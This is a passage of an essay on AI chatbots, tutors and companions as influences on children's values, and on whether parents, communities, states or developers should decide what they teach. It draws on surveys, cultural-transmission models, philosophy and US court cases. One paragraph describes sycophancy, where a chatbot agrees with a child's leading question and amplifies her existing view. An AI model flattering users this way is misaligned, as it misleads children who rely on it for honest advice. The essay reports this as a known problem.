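# AI tutors and companions as influences on children's values, and who should decide what they teach

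## How children use AI, and how values pass between generations

Children learn their society's norms and values from people, institutions and media, which social scientists call socializing agents. These include parents, teachers, clergy, friends, books and television. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many children have also had software they can ask questions about fractions or about God. Companies decide, within limits, how it answers. People now disagree about whether companies should have that power, or whether it should belong to parents, to communities and governments, or increasingly to children themselves as they grow up.

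"Values" here includes religious belief, politics, sexual morality, manners, obedience, ambition, and what a person owes to relatives. Nearly every parent wants a child to learn not to be cruel, and nobody minds much who teaches it, but people disagree about the other values and who should teach them.

### Tutors, assistants, companions and toys

An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo, explains schoolwork or guides study. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions on almost any subject. An AI companion, such as Character.AI, Nomi or Replika, is designed for an ongoing personal relationship, which may involve friendship, role play or emotional support. An AI toy is a doll or stuffed animal that holds the same kind of conversation, often with children too young to type. Recommendation feeds on YouTube and TikTok are also AI, as Robb reminds parents in *Talk, Trust, and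 Trade-Offs*, but they choose what a child sees next and do not hold conversations.

"Tutor" and "companion" describe uses of AI better than they describe products. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's media, found that 38% of children aged 9 to 17 had used a dedicated AI learning tool. When asked which AI tool they used most, however, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% named something from Google, and only 4% named an educational product. So most AI tutoring probably happens inside a general assistant, and companionship works in much the same way. A girl can have her essay checked and later describe a fight with her best friend in the same chat. A rule that covers only "tutors" or only "companions" will miss much of what children do with AI.

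### How many children use them, and for what

Most American teenagers now use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17, found that 64% used them and about three in ten did so daily. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but this does not seem to stop many younger children. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which used a national sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. The JED Foundation, a mental health organisation, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

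All of these surveys cover only children aged nine or older, so they miss most of the children who would play with an AI toy. The evidence on younger children is mostly anecdotal. For example, in *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026), one teenager says his six-year-old brother already talks to chatbots.

What children use AI for is harder to measure than how many of them use it. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers teenagers' purposes, using the same Pew survey, which ran from 25 September to 9 October 2025. The best comparison outside the United States is *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026). It is based on a survey of about 2,850 teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States in November and December 2025, all of whom had already used a chatbot.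 For the JED survey, the fullest breakdown is in a Bulgarian news report, Dir.bg's *90% от децата използват AI чатботове*.

| Survey | Respondents | Schoolwork | Feelings or advice | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, all teenagers | 54% | 12% emotional support or advice | 16% casual conversation |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17, AI users only (1,032 of 1,204), March 2026 | 85% | 49% decisions about their future; 37% feelings or personal problems | not asked in this form |
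| JED Foundation, from Dir.bg | US, 9–17 | 58% | 57% emotional support | 12% friendship and company |
| Bickham and colleagues | US, 13–17, frequent use among chatbot users | 53% | 31% expressing thoughts and feelings | 30% socializing |
| Bickham and colleagues | Brazil, same basis | 69% | 34% | 34% |
| Bickham and colleagues | France, same basis | 50% | 14% | 13% |

Schoolwork is at or near the top in every row of the table. The figures on feelings vary much more, and Pew's 12% and JED's 57% are very unlikely to measure the same thing. Pew asked teenagers whether they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot, while the JED figure includes children who turn to one when they are sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. A 15-year-old in Texas told Chatterjee that he was so frightened of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. He would count towards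 JED's figure but might well have answered no to Pew. RAND researchers asked people aged 12 to 21 about seeking help from chatbots when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and 19.2% said they had, up from 13.1% a year before (The Washington Times, 2026). Because those two surveys were similar, the rise is better evidence of a trend than any comparison across the rows of the table.

Hinduja and Patchin (*Journal of Adolescence*, 2026) surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, reports that among those who used conversational AI, 85% did so for entertainment and 65.6% for advice. The survey's estimate of daily use was 11.4%, according to Florida Atlantic University's release, *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*. That is lower than Pew's estimate of three in ten. Common Sense Media found that 29% of teenagers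 used some form of AI every day, which is closer to Pew's figure.

The best-known figure for teenagers' use of AI companions, 72%, may be too high. It is the share of 1,060 American teenagers who told Common Sense Media in April and May 2025 that they had used one. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", which could include ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Robb, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. A more useful figure from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) is the 33% who used companions for social interaction and relationships, a category that includes everything from conversation practice to romance. The Rithm Project asked a narrower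 question of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 and found that 15% were in relationships with AI characters, according to KEYT. Together with the Pew and JED figures, this suggests that somewhere between an eighth and a third of American teenagers have used AI for some kind of company.

Teenagers' chatbot use differs so much between countries that American figures are a poor guide to other places. Among teenagers who had tried a chatbot, Bickham and colleagues found that 46% in Brazil used one daily, compared with 36% in the United States and 20% in France. Seventy per cent of the Brazilians called chatbots moderately or very important in their daily lives, compared with 30% of the French.

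Children may also use chatbots without preferring them to people. Common Sense Media asked children whom they would go to first. For decisions about their future, 75% chose a trusted adult, 14% a friend and 5% a chatbot. For feelings and personal problems, 5% again chose a chatbot. Chatbots did well only for schoolwork, where 23% of all children and 38% of those aged 16 and 17 chose one. But among children who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 2% of the happiest. A single survey cannot show whether unhappiness leads children to use AI or AI makes them unhappy. Either way, the chatbot's answers matter most for these less happy children, who may have the fewest people to talk to.

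### Five routes from a chatbot to a child

A socializing agent can influence a child in several ways at once. The most obvious is instruction, as when a tutor tells a pupil to credit other people's ideas. Children also learn through modelling, when they copy someone's behaviour without being taught to. A system that always sets out two sides of an argument models one way to argue. Testimony leads a child to believe something because a source asserts it. Approval, given as praise or sympathy ("you were right to be angry with her"), teaches a child which feelings and choices earn a warm response. Habit is the slowest influence. A boy who consults a chatbot before every decision gets used to relying on it, whatever advice it gives.

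Some survey findings bear on these routes. Testimony works only if the child trusts the source. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, at least two-thirds of teenagers described a chatbot they used at least weekly as accurate, and in the United States 61% called it unbiased. These figures presumably leave out the most distrustful teenagers, who would not use a chatbot that often. Only 35% of the children in Common Sense Media's sample knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. As for approval, a quarter of those who had discussed their feelings with AI said that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do. Of daily users, 42% thought a month without AI would be hard, which is at least a sign of habit.

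These findings show that the conditions for influence exist, but none of them measures a change in anyone's values. Experiments are needed to test whether such a change occurs.

### The arithmetic of transmission

Parents competed with other influences on their children long before chatbots existed. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built mathematical models of culture based on population genetics, distinguished three ways a trait can spread: vertical transmission from parents to their children, oblique transmission from other adults and institutions, such as teachers and churches, and horizontal transmission between peers. In *Cultural Transmission*, the economists Bisin and Verdier (2020) keep these three routes and treat what parents do as a deliberate choice.

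In the simplest version a child either has a trait (say, the parents' religion) or lacks it. With probability *d* the parents pass it on directly. If they fail, which happens with probability 1 − *d*, the child copies someone at random from the parents' generation, and a share *q* of those people have the trait. The chance that the child ends up like the parents is therefore

P = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

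This formula appears in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023), with τ in place of *d*. If *d* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, the child takes on the trait with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

A chatbot fits awkwardly into the scheme, since it is neither an adult nor a classmate. But in a related model, Bisin and Verdier write outside influence as a weighted average of role models, and one of those role models could be software. Suppose that half of all outside influence on the child now comes from an AI that shows the trait 10% of the time. These AI figures are invented for illustration; nobody has measured them. Then *q* falls from 0.3 to 0.2, halfway between 0.3 and 0.1, and the child's chance of taking the trait falls from 0.72 to 0.68. In a family with less influence on the child, where *d* is 0.2, the same AI lowers the chance from 0.44 to 0.36,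 a drop twice as large because outsiders have twice as much influence on that child.

In general the loss equals (1 − *d*) × *w* × (*q* − *a*), where *w* is the AI's share of outside influence and *a* is how often the AI shows the trait. If a family's faith is more common in the chatbot's answers than among its neighbours, *a* is larger than *q*, so the loss is negative and the chatbot helps the parents pass on their faith. This might be true for a small religious minority in a town that is mostly indifferent to religion.

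In Bisin and Verdier's version, parents also choose how hard to work at passing on the trait, weighing the effort against how much they would mind a child who turns out differently. Under a standard assumption about how burdensome effort is, the best choice is *d* = (1 − *q*) × *v*, where *v* measures how much they mind, so parents try harder when their trait is rare outside the home. In the invented example, the first family is strongly committed and responds to the AI by raising *d* from 0.6 to about 0.69, which more than offsets the AI's effect and raises its chance of success from 0.72 to about 0.75. The second family is less committed. It raises *d* from 0.2 to about 0.23 and recovers only part of its loss, ending near 0.38 instead of 0.36.

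That result depends on parents knowing what the child hears, and they often don't. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reported that in the Pew survey 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. Even parents who know that their child uses a chatbot may not know what it told her about God or sex.

The model leaves out at least two important things, one of which is scale. In the model, children who don't acquire their parents' trait each copy a different adult, who may or may not have it. But millions of children may consult the same chatbot, and its developer can shift *q* for all of them in an afternoon with one revision. *Cultural Transmission and Religion* extends the approach to religious leaders and institutions, who deliberately try to influence what a population believes. A company that writes rules for its chatbot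 has more in common with them than with a random neighbour, even if it doesn't want to convert anybody.

The basic formula also omits the child's own judgment. It assumes that children take on values either from their parents or from outside the family. Some later models that Bisin and Verdier review let children choose part of their identity, which is more realistic for teenagers.

### Where a chatbot's values come from

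A chatbot has values if it regularly favours some considerations and answers over others, whether or not it believes anything. If a 13-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is all right to lie to a friend to get out of going to her party, five things determine the reply.

A developer first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of writing. The model learns how people argue about white lies, and it learns most from the languages and groups that have written most. At this stage it can continue a text in the voice of a priest about as easily as in the voice of an internet troll.

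Post-training then selects among those voices. The developer's staff and contractors write sample answers or judge which of two answers is better. Some developers also write down principles and have a model grade answers against them. Further training makes the favoured kind of answer more likely. If the chatbot gently suggests that the girl tell her friend the truth, the suggestion probably comes from this training. The developer makes a moral choice when it decides which answers to favour, whether or not its staff think of it as one.

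The operator's instructions come next. An operator is a company or school that builds a product on somebody else's model, and it can add written instructions before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. A tutoring company may tell the model to steer back to algebra. A companion app may tell it to play a charming rogue who looks down on honesty, and the same girl asking the same question would then get rather different advice.

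A system with memory also uses what it has kept from earlier chats. If the girl wrote last month that this friend had humiliated her at school, the reply may favor her side more.

The last factor is the conversation itself. Chatbots tend to go along with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, so a child who asks "It's fine to lie about this, right?" is more likely to get agreement than one who asks "Would it be mean to lie about this?" In a long conversation, the answers can shift further in the direction the child was already leaning. Some of what looks like the chatbot's influence on her is therefore her own opinion, repeated back in better wording.

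Control over the five is very uneven. Developers control the first two, which reach every user of the model, and limit what operators may do with the third. The child controls most of the fifth without knowing it. Parents come late in the sequence and can use only the settings the company offers.

### A question for the chatbot

A child types: "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?"

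The message doesn't give the child's age, country or religion. It also treats attendance and belief as one question, though parents can make a child attend services, at least while the child is young, without being able to make the child believe. Almost any reply takes a side. "That's something to talk over with your parents" supports the parents, and it may be useless to a child who has tried. "No, what you believe is up to you" is in one sense a plain fact, but it is also a doctrine about conscience that some devout families reject. A warm account of what the services mean would please many parents, but others would see it as a software company preaching. If the chatbot declines to answer, the child will ask a friend or a different chatbot. So far, the developer has mostly chosen which reply to give.

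## The view that parents should decide

Keri Rodrigues is president of the National Parents Union, an American group that campaigns for children and families. She found out that her youngest son had been asking the chatbot in his Bible app about sin, and she had hoped he would bring such questions to her. She explained in Alaska Public Media's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* that not everything in life is black and white, and "it's my job as his mom to help him navigate that".

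The mother was bothered that her son had asked a Bible app about sin at all, not that the app had got sin wrong. It presumably told him something close to what a church would have. People who think parents should decide may therefore want either control over what a machine teaches their child about right and wrong, or the chance to do that teaching themselves.

Early in 2026 the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, argued that parents who fight schools and doctors over what their children hear are giving up authority at home to algorithms and AI companions. It urged them to defend the "God-given gift of stewarding your child's worldview" as hard at home as they do elsewhere. Robert Maginnis, a retired army officer at the Family Research Council, goes further in The Washington Stand's *When Children Ask the Machine* (2026). He believes that AI systems learn mostly from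 a culture that has rejected the Bible on sexuality, identity and morality, and that they now disciple the teenagers who bring them their troubles. He also fears "moral deskilling", in which children who hand hard questions to a machine miss the struggle that would have formed their character. He wants families to discuss such questions at home and with their pastors instead, which would seem to rule out a religious chatbot as well as a secular one.

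Nobody has to be religious to hold this view. Rodrigues appealed only to her job as a mother, and the philosophers who have developed it most fully give reasons an atheist could accept.

### A way of life to pass on

Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, defended parents' rights in *Right and Wrong* (1978) as part of the parents' own freedom. He treats raising a child as a continuation of forming one's own values and planning one's own life, which adults may do without interference. Swift, in *Parents' Rights, Children's Religion*, reads him as deriving the right from parents' religious freedom as individuals. Munzer, in *Persons and Consequences*, discusses Fried's book under the heading of "absolutist deontology", the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. Fried does not base the right on results, so a study showing that chatbots give sounder moral advice than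 fathers would not weaken his argument.

Freedom to run one's own life doesn't obviously include freedom to run the life of a child, who is a separate person and can't leave. Fried therefore needs some further reason to treat the two freedoms as one. Swift observes that nobody thinks they may raise a neighbour's child in their own religion, and asks why parents may do this with their own children.

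The political theorist William Galston gives more consideration to the child. In *Freedom of Conscience*, Galston (2004) defends "expressive liberty", a presumption that people may live by their own understanding of what gives life meaning. He describes it as religious freedom extended to convictions of every kind, so a humanist or socialist father has the same claim as a Baptist one. He bases it on value pluralism, Isaiah Berlin's idea that there are many real goods that nobody can rank in a single order, so no one way of life is best for everybody. A government must justify any restriction of expressive liberty.

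Galston considers raising children in line with one's deepest commitments an essential part of this liberty. For many people, bringing up children is the main way they act on their convictions, and a devout mother who had to keep quiet at home about what she thinks matters most would hardly be living her own life. But in *Parents, Government, and Children*, Galston (2012) also recognizes the child's interest in developing and the state's interest in civil order, and says that the child's separate existence limits what parents may do. He would not let them bring up a child to be servile. He doubts, however, that children have a right to an open future, an objection that bears on the case for the child's own growing capacity.

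### What the child gains

Some defenders of this view appeal to the closeness of families. The philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman argued in 1980 that intimacy between parents and children requires privacy and some parental control over what influences the child. Critics replied that wanting to be close to another adult doesn't give someone the right to manage that adult's beliefs. Robinson (2017) thinks both sides have put too much weight on what parents want from intimacy. In *Liberal-Democratic States Should Privilege Parental Efforts to Instill Identities and Values*, he tries to show that children themselves benefit from sharing their parents' identity and values.

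Robinson's evidence comes mostly from psychologists who study young immigrants. These psychologists group the immigrants by whether they keep up their family's culture and whether they take part in the wider society. Those who did both tended to be happier with life and better adjusted at school, while those who had given up their family's culture showed weaker psychological adjustment. Among both immigrant and non-immigrant adolescents, wider gaps between parents' and children's values were also associated with poorer adjustment. In a survey of 12,386 young Americans, those who had reached a clear sense of what their ethnicity meant to them reported more self-esteem, purpose and academic confidence.

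These are correlations, and the cause could easily run the other way, since a teenager may reject his parents' values because he is unhappy at home. Robinson also uses ethnic identity as a stand-in for parents' values, which is rather loose, since a girl may be proud to be Punjabi and still reject her father's views on marriage.

Even taken at face value, the findings show better outcomes for young people who joined in the wider society and explored their identity for themselves. They give parents good reason to want a chatbot that doesn't disparage the family's traditions, but much less reason to want one that never mentions other traditions.

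### Knowledge of the child, and the power of a few companies

Parents also know things about their child that a chatbot doesn't. A mother may know that her eight-year-old lies awake worrying about hell, or that his question about sin is really about the money he took from his brother. Swift, who wants to greatly reduce parents' rights, still accepts that parents may be especially well placed to see a child's talents and interests.

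But knowing a child well doesn't tell a parent what is right. A mother may be able to judge when and how her son should hear about hell without knowing whether it exists. Parents also know only some of what their children do with chatbots. Rodrigues learned of her son's questions after he had asked them, and some parents don't know that their teenager uses a chatbot at all. By the time a boy is 15, he may have told a chatbot that remembers old conversations more about his worries than he has told his father. The argument from parents' knowledge of their children is strongest for small children and weakens as they grow up.

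The argument from pluralism requires only that parents differ from one another, not that they be wise or well informed. Galston illustrates the danger of a single authority with two Supreme Court cases. In 1940 the Court let a Pennsylvania school district make Jehovah's Witness children salute the flag, which Witnesses considered idolatry. Three years later it reversed itself, and Justice Robert Jackson wrote that "no official, high or petty, can prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics or religion. Galston thinks illiberal regimes typically try to come between parents and children to replace many family traditions with one official culture.

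Parents' mistakes vary from family to family, while a developer's mistake reaches every child who asks, and most young users rely mainly on OpenAI or Google. A company can't expel a child for refusing to salute the flag, as school boards once did, and a family can close the app. But a company can reach far more children than a school board can, and it can influence them without compulsion.

This seems the best of the four arguments when the alternative to parents is a chatbot. But it doesn't support only leaving the decision to parents, since anyone who fears one company's morality could also ask for more companies, or for chatbots that take fewer sides.

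### Sharing values and shaping them

Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift agree that children need parents but reject much of what Fried and Galston claim on parents' behalf. They think a child's interest in autonomy severely limits parents' right to shape the child's values, according to *Family Values* (2014), a Crooked Timber post about their book of the same name.

They begin by asking why children should have parents at all, when a state institution could feed and clothe them. They answer that a child needs a close relationship with particular adults who love her and also have authority over her. She learns self-control and empathy from people she admires and wants to resemble. Such a relationship requires parents to be open and fairly spontaneous. A father who kept all of his faith or politics out of family life would be holding himself back from his daughter. So being a parent gives someone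 only the rights needed for that kind of relationship.

Swift tests the idea by imagining robots that could raise children as well as parents do, or slightly better. He thinks adults could still reasonably want to keep parenthood, because looking after a child's interests in a close, loving relationship is a distinctive good in an adult's life. But those interests include becoming able to judge for herself, and the good of being a parent, as he understands it, does not lie in getting the child to share the parent's beliefs.

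Brighouse and Swift (2017), in *Family Values Reconsidered*, admit that their book had blurred some distinctions, and separate three things a parent might do:

- share values spontaneously, as when a father groans at the news;
- share them deliberately, as when he takes his daughter to church so that she knows what matters to him;
- try to get her to hold them.

They defend both kinds of sharing but are less sure about deliberate influence, though they leave some room for it. Swift is stricter in his own article. He concludes that parents who deliberately steer a child towards their religion, or away from all religion, exceed their authority even if she grows up able to think for herself. In his view, they may take her to services as an introduction but may not require her to go every week for years. He makes an exception for honesty and for treating other people as equals, which he says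 parents have a duty to instil, but these values do not belong to any one family.

Many parents will find it impossible to treat their faith as an enthusiasm, like cricket, that a child may take or leave, especially if they believe the child faces damnation. Andrée-Anne Cormier argues that some religious parents can connect authentically with a child only by bringing him into the faith, and that he might later agree it was worth it. Brighouse and Swift answer that this would make the relationship depend on whatever a parent happens to need. Swift concedes that for some parents every option involves some moral loss, and he recognizes that his account is most demanding for the parents who have the least reason to accept it.

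### Leaving instructions with a machine

If parents could instruct chatbots, a father could have one answer his daughter's questions about God as a Catholic would, even when she asks while he is at work.

Brighouse and Swift's account gives the father little support, because the exchange isn't spontaneous and his daughter doesn't get closer to him by talking to software. Swift draws a similar line between helping a child with homework, which is part of family life, and choosing an elite private school, which is not. Even Cormier's argument fails here, since it depends on a connection between parent and child, and the father is absent.

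The closest thing Swift permits is Sunday school, which he thinks might be justified for a limited time if parents can't explain their religion adequately at home and the teachers don't press the children to believe. By that standard, the chatbot could tell the girl what Catholics, including her father, believe and why it matters to them, but it could not try to make her a Catholic. The father could have it teach her honesty, though anyone else could do the same.

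This doesn't mean that the developer should decide instead. Swift objects just as much to schools that steer children towards atheism, and a company that used its chatbot to draw children away from their parents' religion would be doing the same thing. He also thinks that the state can't police family life without damaging what makes it valuable, so it has to leave parents some room to misuse their authority. The father might well be free to give his instruction even if, on Swift's view, he shouldn't.

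Fried's and Galston's arguments favour the father much more. Parents have long delegated moral teaching to schools, clergy and grandparents, and a machine that follows their instructions looks like one more delegate. One existing product of roughly this kind is Text with Jesus, an app that Bitdefender describes as encouraging users to pick a denomination. *The Economist* puts its users at about 150,000. Its founder says his own mother thinks the idea crosses a line. Pluralism also favours the father, since many chatbots with different instructions are less worrying than one chatbot with a single outlook.

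His knowledge of his daughter helps him less, because when he writes an instruction in March, he can't know what she will ask in June, or why. And Rodrigues would have no use for the feature, because the app that troubled her was already a Bible app. A parent's right to instruct a machine therefore rests mainly on the parent's liberty and on pluralism, and only a little on the child's need for a close family. Whether real parental controls allow such instructions is a separate, practical question.

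### What the American cases held

American parents who want authority over schools often cite a line of Supreme Court decisions that began more than a century ago. The Court has protected parents in most of these cases, but each time within limits.

| Case | What the Court decided | What it did not decide |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer v. Nebraska (1923) | Nebraska could not punish a teacher for teaching German to a young pupil; parents' liberty includes hiring such a teacher | That parents may ignore compulsory schooling or reasonable rules for schools |
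| Pierce v. Society of Sisters (1925) | Oregon could not force nearly all children into public schools | That private schools are free of state inspection and regulation |
| Prince v. Massachusetts (1944) | Massachusetts could punish a guardian who had a nine-year-old offer religious magazines on the street | That the state comes first in a child's upbringing; the Court still gave parents that place |
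| Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972) | Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after eighth grade | That parents with purely secular objections get the same exemption, or that parents win against a child who wants to stay in school |
| Mahmoud v. Taylor (2025) | A Maryland school district probably violated parents' religious freedom by refusing to excuse their children from lessons with LGBTQ-themed storybooks | That parents may remove the books from the classroom |

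Bellwether's *What the Supreme Court’s Mahmoud v. Taylor Decision Means for Schools* (2025) treats Mahmoud as building on Pierce. The parents who brought the case were Muslim, Jewish and Christian, according to Education Next's *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor*, so the claim to authority over a child's moral education is not confined to conservative Christians. They lost in two lower courts before the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in their favor, according to Syracuse University's *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. Bomboy (2025) explains in *Supreme Court rules parents can opt out children from LGBTQ storybooks* that the Court granted a preliminary injunction, which is not a final judgment, because the parents were likely to win.

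The test the Court applied seems like it could cover chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* (2025) explains that courts must closely examine a government action that substantially interferes with a child's religious development, or that poses "a very real threat of undermining" the beliefs parents want to pass on. A companion that talks to a child every night can surely pose that threat if a picture book read aloud in class can.

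But the constitutional rights in these cases restrain only government bodies, such as states and school boards, and OpenAI is a private company. A Muslim mother may have a strong constitutional claim if a public school teacher tells her son something about marriage that she objects to, but she has no such claim against OpenAI if ChatGPT tells him the same thing at home. If a public school required pupils to use an AI tutor, the requirement would come from the government, so religious parents could ask for an opt-out under Mahmoud. Parents with secular objections would find that harder, since Mahmoud rests on religious freedom.

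The cases would also help parents more against a legislature that tried to dictate what chatbots teach children than against the chatbots' developers. Any direct claim against a developer needs another basis, such as a contract, ordinary liability law or one of the statutes legislators are now considering.

### Parents who disagree, and parents who do harm

Parents disagree with each other about nearly everything discussed here. The view that parents should decide allows for disagreement between families, since the argument from pluralism starts from it, but disagreement within a family is a harder problem. If a Hindu mother and an atheist father share a daughter, the view doesn't settle which of them decides what an AI teaches her, and in practice the parent who set up the account may decide.

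Defenders of this view can reply that families settled disagreements about values before software existed, and that outsiders gain no right to decide just because two parents disagree. When parents separate, American courts often let each of them share a religion with the child unless there is evidence of harm. A chatbot could follow a similar rule by telling the child what each parent believes and declining to promote either view unless both parents ask it to. This rule is workable, but someone other than the parents has to write it.

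Parents who neglect or harm their children are a more serious problem. While defending parental rights, Anglican Ink reports Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet's complaint that some homeschooling parents set out to isolate and indoctrinate their children. It also quotes the political theorist Amy Gutmann, who sees "no a priori reason to favor one paternalistic agent over another". The usual reply to Gutmann is that parents differ from other paternalistic agents because most of them love the child and will still be there in ten years to live with the results.

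That is true of most parents, but Galston doesn't claim it is true of all. He doubts that anyone seriously thinks parents' claims always win, and he lets the state intervene against what he calls the core evils of the human condition. The American Prospect's *Liberal Pluralism*, a review of his book, criticizes him for often being vague about what his principles mean, and that criticism has some force here. Beatings are an easy case, but it is much less clear what his limits imply for a father who tells the AI to teach that gay people are damned, when his son is asking because he thinks he is gay.

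At a minimum, letting parents decide requires some protections that they can't switch off. A child who tells a chatbot that her father hits her needs to hear how to get help, and a reply that sends her back to him could be dangerous. Some parents will never open the settings, so even a firm believer in parental authority has to leave the defaults to developers or legislators.

### The child who has to go to services

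A child might ask a chatbot, "My parents make me go to services. Do I have to believe it?" A developer who accepted this view would have the chatbot first check what the parents had asked for. If they wanted answers from within their own tradition, the chatbot would give one. For a Catholic family, it might explain that the Church wants faith to be freely chosen, that many believers have doubts, and that a priest would be glad to talk about them. If the parents had asked it to avoid religion, it would tell the child that and suggest asking them instead.

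Without instructions, the chatbot would say something like, "That's a good question to take to your parents. You could tell them which part you find hard to believe." It would not add that belief is up to the child, so that her parents, who may agree, could say so first and in their own way. If the child seemed frightened of what would happen at home, the chatbot would stop deferring to her parents and help her find another adult she could trust.

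Brighouse and Swift's account would support a fuller reply: "Your parents may take you along to show you what matters to them, so you could ask them why it does. You'll work out for yourself what you believe." Fried and Galston would probably let the parents have the last sentence left out.

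## The view that communities and states should decide

Governments have long decided some of the values children learn at school. In the 1980s Maine required its public schools to teach virtue and morality for at least half an hour a week, and California required lessons in kindness to pets, according to Sherry (1988), in *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society*.

People who want someone other than parents to decide what AI teaches children tend to make one of two claims, which they often conflate. The civic claim is that a democratic public may require every child to learn certain values, such as tolerance, because these children will one day govern each other. The communal claim is that a religious, ethnic or linguistic community may pass on its own way of life, even if most of the country doesn't share it. These claims can easily conflict. For example, requiring every child to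 learn respectfully about other religions may make it harder for a small sect to keep its young people.

### Sharing authority over education

Amy Gutmann developed the civic claim in *Democratic Education* (1987), which Sherry reviews. She begins with three simpler answers. Plato would have the state teach every child the one good life. In a tradition that goes back to Locke, parents control education. In another, from Mill, professional educators control it and stay neutral so that children can choose for themselves.

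She thinks each of these leaves something out. It is undemocratic to impose even the best way of life on people who aren't persuaded of it. Parents shouldn't have complete control, because children belong to a state as well as a family, and some parents (she mentions racists) won't teach a child to reason about how to live. Neutral experts forget that people want children to have good character as well as plenty of options.

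Gutmann therefore divides authority between parents, who nurture children, professionals, who teach them, and officials answerable to voters, who organise the schools. As Gutmann (1993) explains in *Democracy & democratic education*, the goal is "conscious social reproduction", in which citizens decide together how to educate the people who will later make the same decisions. On this view, voters have the right to choose the curriculum even if they choose badly.

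But Gutmann sets two limits on what communities and states may choose. Her principle of non-repression bars the state and any group within it from using education to restrict rational thought about different ways of life. Her principle of non-discrimination bars anyone from denying a child the education a citizen needs. Non-repression also requires schools to teach honesty, nonviolence, toleration and mutual respect, so it isn't neutral. People need these values to argue about how to live.

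An AI tutor would break the non-repression rule if it refused to explain to a Baptist pupil why some people are atheists, or if it ridiculed Baptists to an atheist. *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education* quotes Gutmann's view that enforcing any moral ideal of education, liberal or conservative, without citizens' consent subverts democracy. This creates a difficulty for developers, because no citizen voted on the post-training of the model inside a school's tutor, although voters can at least replace the school board that bought it.

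### How far civic education reaches into belief

The philosopher Eamonn Callan argues that ideals of freedom and toleration won't last unless each generation learns allegiance to them. In *Creating Citizens*, he accepts that teaching this allegiance will limit diversity. He wants future citizens to be able to discuss laws in terms that people of other faiths could accept. O'Leary writes in *Callan's Citizens* that this ability depends on accepting what John Rawls called the burdens of judgement, the idea that people who reason freely and competently may still reach different conclusions.

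Rawls thought a reasonable citizen could accept this idea in politics and reject it in religion. Callan thinks this would destroy a person's integrity. He argues that someone convinced that only unreason could lead anyone to defend abortion can hardly look for fair terms in good conscience with people who defend it. If Callan is right, civic education has to affect how a child thinks about her own religion. O'Leary finds the argument mostly convincing, but says that the trait Callan calls justice sounds more like tolerance. He also doubts that the patriotism Callan hopes to add can compete with the attachments people form in private life.

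The political theorist Stephen Macedo wants civic education to make more limited claims. *Liberal Civic Education and Religious Fundamentalism* (Van Norden, 1995) describes him as a defender of political liberalism, which tries to do without a liberal ideal of life as a whole. Macedo acknowledges that this approach still affects religion. In *Multiculturalism and the Religious Right*, he writes that liberal institutions shape people's deepest moral commitments so that they support liberalism, and he considers this legitimate. He thinks people don't become good citizens just because the government leaves them alone.

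Suppose a 12-year-old asks her school's AI tutor why a boy in her class, who is a Jehovah's Witness, doesn't celebrate birthdays. On Macedo's view, the tutor should explain the belief and tell her that the boy has every right to act on it. Callan would also want her to learn that a sensible person could hold it. Some parents would strongly object to that further lesson, even though they would welcome the one about the boy's rights.

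### The Hawkins County readers

In 1983 a group of fundamentalist Christian families in Hawkins County, Tennessee, complained about the reading books that the public schools used up to eighth grade. According to *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, the books' subjects included evolution, magic and women with successful careers. Some of the complaints were about particular stories, but Macedo concentrates on the more general objection that the books presented many religions evenhandedly. The parents wanted their children to learn that other religions were false.

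The families asked only that their children miss the reading classes, cover the work at home and take the same state tests as everybody else. Some schools agreed at first, but within weeks the county board made the books compulsory and suspended children who refused to read them. After an eight-day trial, Judge Thomas Hull ruled for the families and let the children spend reading classes in the library or study hall. He later said that if he had erred, he was proud to have done so "on behalf of individual freedom", as Klein (2021) reports in *Judge Hull and “Scopes II”*.

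An appeals court reversed his ruling in 1987. All three judges voted against the families, for quite different reasons:

- Chief Judge Lively held that the schools had only exposed the children to ideas. They hadn't made anyone profess a belief or perform a forbidden act.
- Judge Kennedy agreed, and added that even if there had been a burden on the families' religion, it would have been justified. She thought children had to read and discuss difficult moral questions to become citizens.
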